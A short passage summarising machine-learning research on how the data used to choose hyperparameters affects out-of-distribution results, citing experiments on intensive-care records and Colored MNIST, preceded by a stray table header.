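| The test data | 10% | 75% | Shape |

Zhang and colleagues measured how the data used to choose settings affected results on intensive-care records. They added a copy of the outcome with about 10% of its values flipped in training and 90% in the test region. When they chose settings on the training regions, ordinary training had an AUC of 0.305, and the best special method reached 0.400. When they chose settings on a region where half the values were flipped, ordinary training reached 0.678, a larger gain than any special method had produced. They also note that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz lost most of the gains on Colored MNIST when they stopped using test data to choose settings.

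A developer who suspects a conflict can instead decide how much iid accuracy to give up, then use a stress test to choose among the models within that limit. In Colored MNIST, the limit would have to be at least 10 percentage points to include the shape rule.
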